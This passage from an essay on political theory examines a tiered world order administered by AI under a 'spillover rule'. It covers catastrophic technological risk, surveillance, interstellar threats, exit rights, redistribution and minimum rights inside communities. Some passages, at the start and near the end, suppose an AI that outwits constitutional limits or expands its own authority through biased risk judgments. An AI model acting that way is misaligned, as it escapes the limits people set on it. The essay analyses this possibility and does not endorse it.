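Even if the AI is willing to accept limits, the remedies are still useful, because two of the three ways its role could grow don't require it to misbehave. Legislatures could give it more tasks, or grateful citizens could approve what it did in a crisis. Constitutional rigidity and emergency protocols restrain legislatures and citizens, who can't outwit a constitution as an AI might. These rules also set out what a willing AI has agreed to.

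A willing AI could still misjudge how far an effect reaches. It would help to separate the system that measures effects from the system that gains authority, and to design them differently so that they don't share a bias. It would also help if finding a spillover seldom gave the top tier more authority. In the groundwater case, even the widest reading of the evidence led only to a board of four towns, and a charge would have left Alder in control of the pump. If such boards and charges always came first, the top tier would gain a decision only by finding that the decision affected everybody.

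## What if almost any decision could affect everyone?

Few decisions affect everybody now, but powerful technology would add to their number, even if people went on deciding the same things as before.

Suppose Alder lets its residents do as they like in their garden sheds. If a shed holds spades and seed trays, the effects stay in the garden. If it holds a leaking drum of weedkiller, the effects may reach the river. If cheap equipment and an AI tutor allow someone to breed a new virus there, the effects could reach every country. Alder's rule is the same in each case, but its spillover scope has grown from a household to the whole world.

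### A ball nobody can put back

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at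 least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Some of the dangers he describes come from powerful states with a reason to strike first, and others from millions of people each doing a little damage, as with greenhouse gases. The spillover rule already assigns both to a world body. The rule is harder to apply to technology that lets a small group do worldwide harm, because it is supposed to leave small groups alone.

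Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, he thinks most cities might escape. If they could instead make a germ in that time that kills billions from a single release, he expects that civilization would probably be gone within a few years.

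He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. At one in a million, a town of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of having such a resident, so Alder could truthfully say that its people were almost certainly harmless. But the world's population would fill 800,000 such towns, and about 8,000 of their residents would use the weapon, though hardly any town's own record would reveal the danger.

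Making people kinder might reduce this kind of risk only slightly. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people who would try to devastate civilization might cut it by only 5% or 10%, because the number of attackers needed could be anywhere from one to thousands, depending on the technology.

### One chance in eight billion

People can also endanger the world without meaning to. Suppose the 10,000 people of Alder can gain $1,000 each, or $10 million in all, by growing a profitable new microbe, which has some tiny chance $p$ of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. If a life is worth $10 million, the expected cost to outsiders is

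$$p \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^7 = 8 \times 10^{16}\,p \text{ dollars}.$$

This equals the gain when $p$ is one in 8 billion. At that probability the microbe kills one person on average, and the risk to each outsider is valued at about an eighth of a cent.

Nobody would notice a loss of an eighth of a cent, and a rule that ignored small losses would leave the decision with Alder. Under a strict spillover rule, all that matters is whom the effects could reach. Even if $p$ is one in a trillion, they could reach the whole world, so the top tier decides according to idealized values.

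A less strict rule would let Alder keep the decision whenever its gain exceeded the expected cost. But somebody would have to know whether $p$ was above or below one in 8 billion. If $p$ is one in a trillion, the expected cost is $80,000, far less than the gain. If it is one in 100 million, the expected cost is $800 million, far more than the gain. Alder could grow the microbe safely for a thousand years and still learn almost nothing about which probability was right.

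Calculation doesn't help much either. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the chance of a disaster, the answer holds only if the expert's argument is sound. If $D$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

$$P(D) = P(D \mid A)\,P(A) + P(D \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose Alder's biologists calculate a risk of disaster of one in a million billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that they have made a mistake, and one chance in a million of disaster if they have, the risk from a mistake alone is one in a billion. That is eight times the break-even probability, and the risk the biologists calculated adds almost nothing to it.

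Physicists have had the same problem. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below $10^{-40}$. The chance of a flaw in the argument is surely much larger. Bostrom writes that before an American nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most. The bomb produced 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had also calculated that the explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and luckily they were right.

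Taking every such risk seriously leads to absurd results. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection, usually called Pascal's mugging: if tiny probabilities matter, anybody can block almost anything by claiming a big enough disaster. A flu virus could adapt to humans in one of Alder's hen houses and start a pandemic, so the strict rule would put the AI in charge of the hens. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is a good reply about training powerful AI, but it doesn't cover risks as small as the one from the hens.

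### Taking over only the dangerous part

One fix is to split the decision, so that the top tier controls the capability that could cause a worldwide disaster and the town decides everything else. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it. A brewer in Birch who wanted a new yeast would send a sequence to one of these companies, which would check that it wasn't part of a dangerous germ. Birch would still make its own decisions about brewing, and the top tier would have to monitor a few suppliers but not people's homes or workshops. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also mentions monitoring DNA synthesis as a way to reduce some biological risks at low cost.

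This works only while the dangerous activity depends on something scarce. If the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries, the top tier can't control them at the source and has to watch the people who might use them. In a system Bostrom describes, everyone would wear a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI would interpret the recordings as they arrive, and human officers would review whatever looks suspicious. He estimates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output.

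Fred would formally keep all his decisions under this system, since the officers would be looking only for mass murder. In practice, his protected domain would shrink a lot. Bostrom warns that people who think everything is on the record might become more guarded and conventional, and that those with unpopular beliefs or ways of living might lose the refuge of anonymity. An order that promised to follow current preferences would then be following the ones people dared to show. The recordings would also let the top tier discover a huge number of new spillovers.

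Even a very accurate monitoring system would flag many innocent people. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are dangerous, and the system catches 99% of them but wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag about 800,000 innocent people, roughly a hundred for every dangerous person it caught. Bostrom thinks that if easily made nuclear weapons had already destroyed a few major cities, the public would probably support locking people up at that ratio.

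Better design could make the monitoring less intrusive. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AIs as monitors and wiping their memories. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and letting each official see only what he needs. Fred's monitor might then report a germ and nothing else. But wiping its memory would also erase evidence that a wrongly accused person might need, so it would have to keep a sealed record of each alarm.

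No town could opt out of surveillance, because one unwatched town might be enough for a disaster. Bostrom makes this argument about states, and compares a state that refused on grounds of privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. He also worries that a warning might come only hours or days before the danger, which would mean building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". A protected domain could survive beside such a system only until someone switched it on.

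### Insurance and walls

Alder could protect Elm's wells by paying into an insurance fund, and it might try to insure the world in the same way. At the break-even probability, a fair premium would be $10 million, which is Alder's whole gain. But the insurance would not work, because the payout would be $80 quadrillion, or very roughly 700 years of the world's present output, and nobody would be left to claim it.

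Making Alder liable for the damage wouldn't work either. If everything in the town is worth $2 billion, it can't lose more than the value of 200 lives. A council that feared only lawsuits would take no more care to avoid killing 8 billion people than to avoid killing 200. The top tier could charge Alder the expected cost beforehand, but it would need to know $p$ to do that.

Insurance suits smaller dangers. If the worst accident at a laboratory would kill 50 people, the laboratory would need $500 million of cover, which an insurer could provide. The insurer's inspectors would visit the laboratory, and nobody would need to watch the rest of the town.

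For greater dangers, the top tier could require containment, such as a sealed laboratory, a remote island or a computer with no outside connection. Monitors would check that the containment holds, much as the river authority checks what enters the river. The monitoring would be constant but limited to a few places, so it would leave ordinary life alone and do little harm to the protected domain.

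A germ has to escape only once. Suppose Alder's microbe sits behind three barriers, each of which fails in one year out of 1,000, and any escape would kill everyone. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three barriers fail in the same year is one in a billion, which is again eight times the break-even figure. The failures probably aren't independent, since one careless technician might leave three doors open. And if nobody suspected the microbe was dangerous, nobody would build the barriers.

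### Living with some risk

People could also accept a small risk of catastrophe in order to govern themselves, as they already do by keeping hens. The order could list ordinary activities, such as keeping poultry, brewing and playing football, and leave them to the communities unless somebody showed specifically how one could harm the whole world. Activities on the list would need no monitoring.

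Birch would bear a risk from Alder's hens without having voted on them, but Alder would bear the same risk from Birch's, and both would get eggs. This defence covers only risks that nearly everybody imposes and benefits from. It wouldn't excuse a laboratory that made a deadly flu more contagious for its own profit.

Small risks also add up. If each of 800,000 towns ran a yearly risk of one in 8 billion, the combined risk would be one in 10,000 a year, or about 1% a century. A numerical limit would therefore have to apply to the total, and each town's share would be far too small to measure. A list of permitted activities is more practical, although it might include something whose danger nobody had noticed.

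An AI that cared greatly about future generations could set the acceptable level of risk close to zero, and the protected domain would disappear without the AI breaking any rule. Because well-informed people disagree about how much safety to give up for freedom, there is good reason to let people choose that level by a worldwide vote based on their current preferences. This would be an exception to the spillover rule, which would base decisions about worldwide risks on idealized values.

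Accepting everyday risks makes sense only if somebody controls the few capabilities that could make those risks large. If people did both, most decisions in the domain would stay there as long as the dangerous technology depended on something scarce. If the technology stopped depending on anything scarce, people would have to choose between watching everybody and accepting a real chance of disaster, and the spillover rule would favour watching.

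### Would distance help?

If Alder and Birch orbited different stars, Birch would never hear Alder's concerts, and it would also escape much worse harms. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts among the disasters that stay on one planet.

The essay nevertheless argues that settling other stars would make the long-term future more dangerous, because some disasters could spread from one star to another. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Another is a self-replicating machine built to wipe out civilizations. The essay's guess is that vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being possible. It treats the machines as certainly possible, but gives them a 75% chance of being able to end a civilization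 that spans the galaxy.

These figures are guesses, but the worry doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Suppose people had settled 100 million star systems, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting such a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be about 10% in the first century and 63% within a thousand years.

A comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objects that people could defend themselves against most of these disasters, and that others rest on shaky physics. *Space settlement and the time of perils* objects more narrowly to the philosopher Toby Ord's view that unaligned AI and vacuum collapse would probably affect every planet if they affected one. It grants that this might be true of vacuum collapse, but argues that a rogue AI or a computer virus needs somebody to receive it, and that some settlers would leave precisely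 to cut off contact. This seems right about viruses, but it is less reassuring about a hostile machine that can travel by itself.

Whether such a machine would succeed depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, presents an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who finds that distance strongly favours a prepared defender. An attacker firing a laser from a galaxy 2.5 million light years away sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A habitat that changes course at random will have moved by then. Fast projectiles can steer, but the defender only has to nudge them off course. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that invasion ships must carry fuel to slow down, which itself takes fuel to accelerate.

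The analysis concerns galaxies with fully developed technology and assumes that known physics is complete. Towns around neighbouring stars would have much less protection. At four light years, only eight years pass between seeing a target and hitting it, and a planet's position is easy to predict that far ahead. Wiblin also says that even a successful defence would require monitoring the defender's whole galaxy for hostile self-replicating machines.

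Physics would eventually limit every spillover. According to another comment on the essay about interstellar travel, the expansion of the universe will cut off our local group of galaxies from other galaxies in 100 to 150 billion years. After that, not even vacuum decay could spread between our group and the others.

Until then, distance would also hamper the top tier. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), which is about war between interstellar civilizations, observes that almost nothing short of a physical visit could verify what a distant civilization said. If a settlement 50 light years away began building a forbidden machine, the news would take 50 years to arrive and an order to stop would take another 50. The top tier would have to send monitors with the settlers and authorize the monitors to act alone. Before the ship left, it would also have to decide what the monitors could interfere with,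 because any correction would arrive decades late.

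## What does the rule miss about people inside a community?

A community might treat some of its own people terribly without ever harming its neighbours, whether it is a town next door or a settlement 50 light years away. Suppose Alder's council ends girls' schooling at ten and lets fathers choose husbands for their fifteen-year-old daughters. All the effects fall on people in Alder, so the spillover rule gives Alder the decision, and the girls have no vote.

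The rule protects individuals by letting each person make the choices that affect only them. But mistreatment always involves at least two people. If a man beats his wife, the rule leaves the matter to the smallest unit that contains them both, which is their household, and he may control it. If the decision went to the town instead, the town might side with him.

Oates's theorem doesn't help the girls either. It assumes that each council makes a Pareto-efficient choice, but a very unjust arrangement can be Pareto-efficient. Serfdom, for example, can be Pareto-efficient because freeing a serf makes his master worse off.

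### The right to leave

Many political theorists answer that people can leave. Chandran Kukathas takes this view furthest, as Fagan (2006) explains in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'*. Kukathas pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities in a sea of mutual toleration. Each may live by its own rules, however illiberal, but none may force anyone to stay. He considers the right to leave the individual's only fundamental right, and thinks every other right either derives from it or is granted by the community. He argues that many cultures don't prize personal autonomy, so a state that imposed it on them would not be tolerating them. He adds that even in liberal societies people do much of what they cherish on a whim.

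As a safeguard, exit is supposed to work like this. People who suffer in a community will go, so cruel communities will shrink, and those who stay presumably prefer to. That requires members to know what else is available, to be able to afford the move, and to have somewhere that will take them. (Tiebout needed much the same assumptions for his towns.)

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin agreed that the right to leave should override any right of the group. But in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) and related essays, she argued that those who most need this right are the least able to use it. Song (2006), in *Religious freedom vs. sex equality*, sets out Okin's reasons. Girls are more likely than boys to get a poor education and to be raised in ways that damage their self-esteem and teach them to defer to existing hierarchies. They are also likely to be pushed into early or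 arranged marriages that they lack the power to leave. A girl who left school at ten may not know that people in other towns live differently, and by twenty she may have three children and no money of her own.

In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), Kukathas accepts that tolerating such communities conflicts with feminism, and he puts toleration first. Better evidence about women's prospects would therefore not settle his dispute with Okin.

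Leaving can be hard even for young men. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath 2010) describes the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some left by choice, and the leader sent others away because polygamy requires fewer men than women. Many later suffered unemployment and substance abuse, and Ben-Porath suggests that their example may discourage other boys from leaving. People can also lose everything they have worked for. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give two Hutterites, members of a Christian group that owns property in common, a share of the assets of the colony that had expelled them.

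How much someone would lose by leaving determines how badly a community can treat them before they go. If a single man would lose 10 by leaving and a mother of four would lose 100, the community can make him up to 10 worse off and her up to 100 worse off before they leave. Exit can also make reform less likely. Suppose 40 of a community's 100 adults want girls to stay at school. If the 15 reformers who find it easiest to leave do so, the reformers' share of the adults falls from 40% to 29% (25 of 85).

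An AI that made moving cheap and built new towns would remove many of these obstacles, especially if it also privately told every adult what else was available. Ben-Porath wants something similar on a human scale. Her "entrance paths" would provide the kind of help with work, leisure and civic life that countries offer immigrants. She prefers this to a stronger right of exit, which can leave a community little control over its own life by requiring changes to its schools and inheritance customs.

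A mother who leaves her community may lose her parents, her faith and perhaps her children, and no grant makes up for that. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist Jacob Levy, who says that a culture people could leave without losing anything would not be a culture.

### People who would not go

Fagan's main objection is that some people cannot seriously consider leaving. He relies on Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani wives in the Netherlands, who have the same legal right to divorce as other wives there. According to Saharso, they are generally taught growing up that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that a woman's standing depends on marriage. If a husband is violent, his wife's own family may refuse to take her back because of the disgrace. If she left, she would probably be banished and could also lose much of her sense of who she is.

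Fagan says that Hindu culture doesn't explicitly condone such abuse, that most of these marriages do no such harm, and that many people do leave the communities they grew up in. One community is weak evidence of how common the problem is, but it is enough to show that a legal right to leave doesn't protect everyone. Fagan (2018) later argued in *The challenge of cultural diversity* that the right may at least help to ease tensions between British politics, liberal theory and human rights law.

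Kukathas, whom Fagan quotes, replies that people are free if they may act on their preferences, whatever those preferences are and however they came to have them.

A protected domain works the same way, since it is based on what people want now, regardless of why they want it. If an abused wife says she wants to stay, that counts as her preference, even if the AI believes she would leave if she were less afraid. Idealized values handle this sort of case well, but the domain excludes them.

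AI could make the problem worse, because a community's own AI tutors could identify each child's doubts and answer them, and so might shape its members far more thoroughly than any preacher. Members' current preferences would mostly reflect what the founders wanted. One remedy is to disregard preferences produced by force or deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* describes a similar limit in Mill, whose freedom of association covers only adults who have not been forced or deceived. But most upbringing involves neither, and Alder's parents may sincerely believe what they teach.

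Young children can't leave a community on their own, and a two-year-old's current preferences are a poor guide to what is good for them, so someone else has to make that judgment. Okin wanted all children to have a nonsexist education that taught them thoroughly about other religions and secular beliefs. Ben-Porath thinks schooling designed to promote autonomy interferes too much, and would aim policies on leaving a community at adults. She also shows how crude intervention can be. After allegations of forced underage marriage and rape, officials removed 439 children and young women from a sect's ranch in Texas, in some cases against the women's expressed wishes.

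One compromise would be to protect only what a child will need to change her mind later. At eighteen, a woman can reject her parents' creed, but she can't undo a mutilation or easily make up eight lost years of school. Banning such harms would end Alder's child marriages and keep its girls in school, while parents could still teach that unbelievers are damned. It wouldn't do much about the real damage to girls' self-esteem, but preventing that would mean policing what families say at home.

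Animals have even less protection. If Alder allows dogfighting, the spillover rule can count the dogs among those affected and still leave the decision to Alder, because the dogs live there too.

Digital minds might be in the worst position. Even if the top tier decides whether a town may create them, somebody must decide how the town treats them afterwards. They might run on a computer the town owns, and their makers could design them to enjoy their work and refuse any offer to move. A right of exit would then be useless to them, and an inspector would learn very little from their stated preferences.

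### Towns that are too generous

Easy exit also causes trouble for towns that treat people well. A city that taxes heavily to support its poor will attract more poor people, as generous American states did, and lose some of its well-off ones. This is the standard reason economists usually assign *redistribution*, meaning taxes and payments that move income from richer to poorer people, to the central government. Oates (1982) gives it in *The New Federalism*, which criticizes President Reagan's plan to hand two major welfare programmes to the states.

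Suppose Alder has 80 well-off households and 20 poor ones. Each well-off household pays 10, so each poor one receives 40. If 20 poor households then arrive from Birch and 20 well-off ones leave, 60 well-off households must support 40 poor ones. Either the payment falls to 15 or the tax rises to about 27.

Oates thinks modest local programmes of redistribution can survive, and that a state has more room for them than a city. But he notes that officials may hold back merely because they fear people will move. He also thinks it unfair to leave poor regions to pay for their own poor. In 1975, poverty was more than twice as common in several southern states as in Massachusetts or Minnesota, and the states with the most poverty were the least able to raise money.

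Agrawal and colleagues describe the main opposing argument, which the economist Mark Pauly made in 1973. If well-off people care mostly about the poor people they live near, each state should choose its own level of help. The matching grants that correct for migration would leave that choice with the state. Oates thinks concern about poverty extends across the country, so helping the poor in one state also benefits people in other states who care about them.

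If concern for strangers counts as a spillover, people in Birch have a stake in how Alder treats its girls, and the rule moves that decision from Alder to the wider order. But if the rule counts their pity, it must also count their disgust at how Alder's residents dress. Pity seems different because it responds to someone's suffering, while disgust responds only to someone's taste. Drawing that distinction, however, requires judging what is really bad for people, which the spillover rule was meant to avoid.

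Lower moving costs help an abused wife leave, but they also make it easier for poor people to move to a town with generous benefits, which strains the town's budget. The town could protect itself by turning poor newcomers away, but then she might have nowhere to go. Central redistribution avoids this conflict because she receives the money wherever she lives.

It is less clear how much this would matter in a very rich order. If Alder's well-off households earned 100 each, the influx would raise their tax from 10% of income to 27%. If AI had raised their incomes to 10,000 and the support stayed at 40, the same influx would raise it from 0.1% to about 0.27%, and hardly anyone would move to avoid that. But people's idea of adequate support tends to rise with their incomes, and if the support also rose a hundredfold, the percentages would be the same as before.

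Abundance could even strengthen the case for the centre. If AI did most of the work, most income might go to the few people who owned land, machines and companies. A town that got half its taxes from one resident would lose that money if he left. Some things, such as a house on the lake or a place in the most popular town, would also stay scarce however rich people became.

The simplest central scheme would pay everyone an equal share of the order's income. But if digital minds counted as people, a town that made 8 billion of them would control about half of the world's shares. The top tier would have to limit the creation of digital minds, or require whoever made a new one to support it from their own share.

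### Who counts as a member?

The spillover rule assumes that the units and their members already exist, which matters a great deal to people on the edge of a community. Under the rule, harm to the lost boys was their sect's own business while they lived there, but any further harm became a spillover once the leader had expelled them.

A vote can't settle who the members are, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in it. *Democracy for the 21th Century* (2015) mentions the view that suburban commuters should have had a vote alongside the residents of central Stockholm, and asks whether a referendum could decide who gets a say in such questions.

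Robert Goodin's 2007 paper *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* proposes that a democracy should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision arising from any possible agenda, regardless of existing borders. The principle covers possible decisions because, if only the actual decision counted, nobody could know who was entitled to vote until the vote was over. Suppose Alder's residents vote on a dam that would flood Birch. Birch's residents would then have a claim to vote only if the dam was approved.

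Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that the principle implies everybody in the world should be able to vote on everything, because almost any electorate could do something that affected almost anyone. He accepts that this may be politically impossible, and may even be undesirable while people have so little empathy for strangers, but he thinks the alternative is worse. If we take existing communities as given, a community where one person in a thousand can vote is no less democratic than one where every adult can, and women who wanted the vote could not have demanded it in the name of democracy.

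Including too many people in a vote can do harm when the decision is small. Goodin thinks it does none, because people with no interest in a proposal would vote at random and make no difference to the result. But suppose Alder's 10,000 residents prefer green benches to red by 6,000 to 4,000, and 8 billion outsiders vote by tossing coins. The outsiders would typically favor one color by tens of thousands of votes, so the residents' choice would win only about 51% of the time.

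One possible repair is a rule, discussed by Angell and Huseby in *The All Affected Principle*, that gives a person more voting weight on a decision the more it affects her. Outsiders would then have no say over Alder's benches. The rule could also help people inside a community. If 1,000 girls each had ten times the weight of Alder's 9,000 other residents in a vote on girls' schooling, they would outvote everyone else. Someone would still have to measure how much a decision affects each person, which raises the same difficulties as measuring spillovers.

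Another repair is to limit what a community may decide. Goodin's conclusion applies to an electorate that could decide anything. If Alder may decide only what its benches look like, its possible decisions affect few outsiders, and a small electorate is enough. The spillover rule already sets such limits by allocating decisions one at a time, so it doesn't lead to a world vote on everything. But somebody outside the town must enforce the limits, and the rule doesn't determine which residents get to vote.

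Goodin suggests guardians for people who can't vote. The guardians need to understand those people's interests and be willing to act on them. Democracies usually rely on parents to do this for children. But in Alder the parents made the rule about schooling, and a digital mind's closest equivalent to a parent may be the company that profits from its work. Both the children and the digital minds would need guardians from outside the community.

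### A floor under every community

The top tier could set minimum rights that every unit must respect. These would apply inside households as well as towns, and could include a confidential way for each member to call for help. That would deal with the worst cases, including the violent husband. Theorists disagree about how much to demand, and the table applies their views to Alder.

| Theorist | What a community must do | What would happen in Alder |
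|---|---|---|
| Kukathas | Let anyone leave | Both rules stay, but nobody may stop a girl from going |
| Parekh | Respect human dignity, protect basic interests as far as it can afford to, threaten no outsiders and keep the allegiance of most members | Depends on whether schooling after ten is a basic interest |
| Kymlicka | Leave members free to question and reject its traditions | Both rules would probably go |
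| Okin | Treat girls and boys equally, including in what it teaches them | Both rules go, and the schools change their lessons |

In *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh argues that requiring minority communities to reform along Okin's lines before they may have group rights is impractical, dangerous and counterproductive. He argues that beyond a certain point nobody can measure inequality between the sexes. He gives the example of Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Outsiders who saw only subordination misunderstood them.

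Governments have already tried to set a worldwide standard through the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, but Santa Clara University's *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* reports that countries have attached more reservations to it than to any other international human rights document. Many object to Article 16, which gives men and women the same rights in marriage and when it ends, mostly on cultural or religious grounds. Countries therefore disagree most about the part of life that a spillover rule leaves to households.

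What the standard contains must depend on somebody's values. If the AI used its idealized values, the standard could grow to cover everything the domain was supposed to protect, perhaps requiring literacy this year and wildflowers in ten years. If all the communities had to agree, Alder could veto any rule against its own practices. A worldwide vote based on current preferences would avoid both problems, but it could give Alder's girls very little if most voters came from places like Alder.

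The least controversial standard would protect only people's ability to leave. It would forbid killing, confinement and child marriage, and require enough schooling for a person to live elsewhere. It isn't neutral, though, because a community that believes leaving leads to damnation has no reason to let its members leave.

For adults, the best arrangement is probably a short standard that people adopt by vote and the AI can't lengthen on its own. If the standard leaves out something important, adults can campaign to add it, and many of them can leave in the meantime. Dogs, small children and minds designed to be content can't campaign or leave. The case for letting idealized values override a vote is strongest for them, but they would also put up the least resistance to a mistaken AI.
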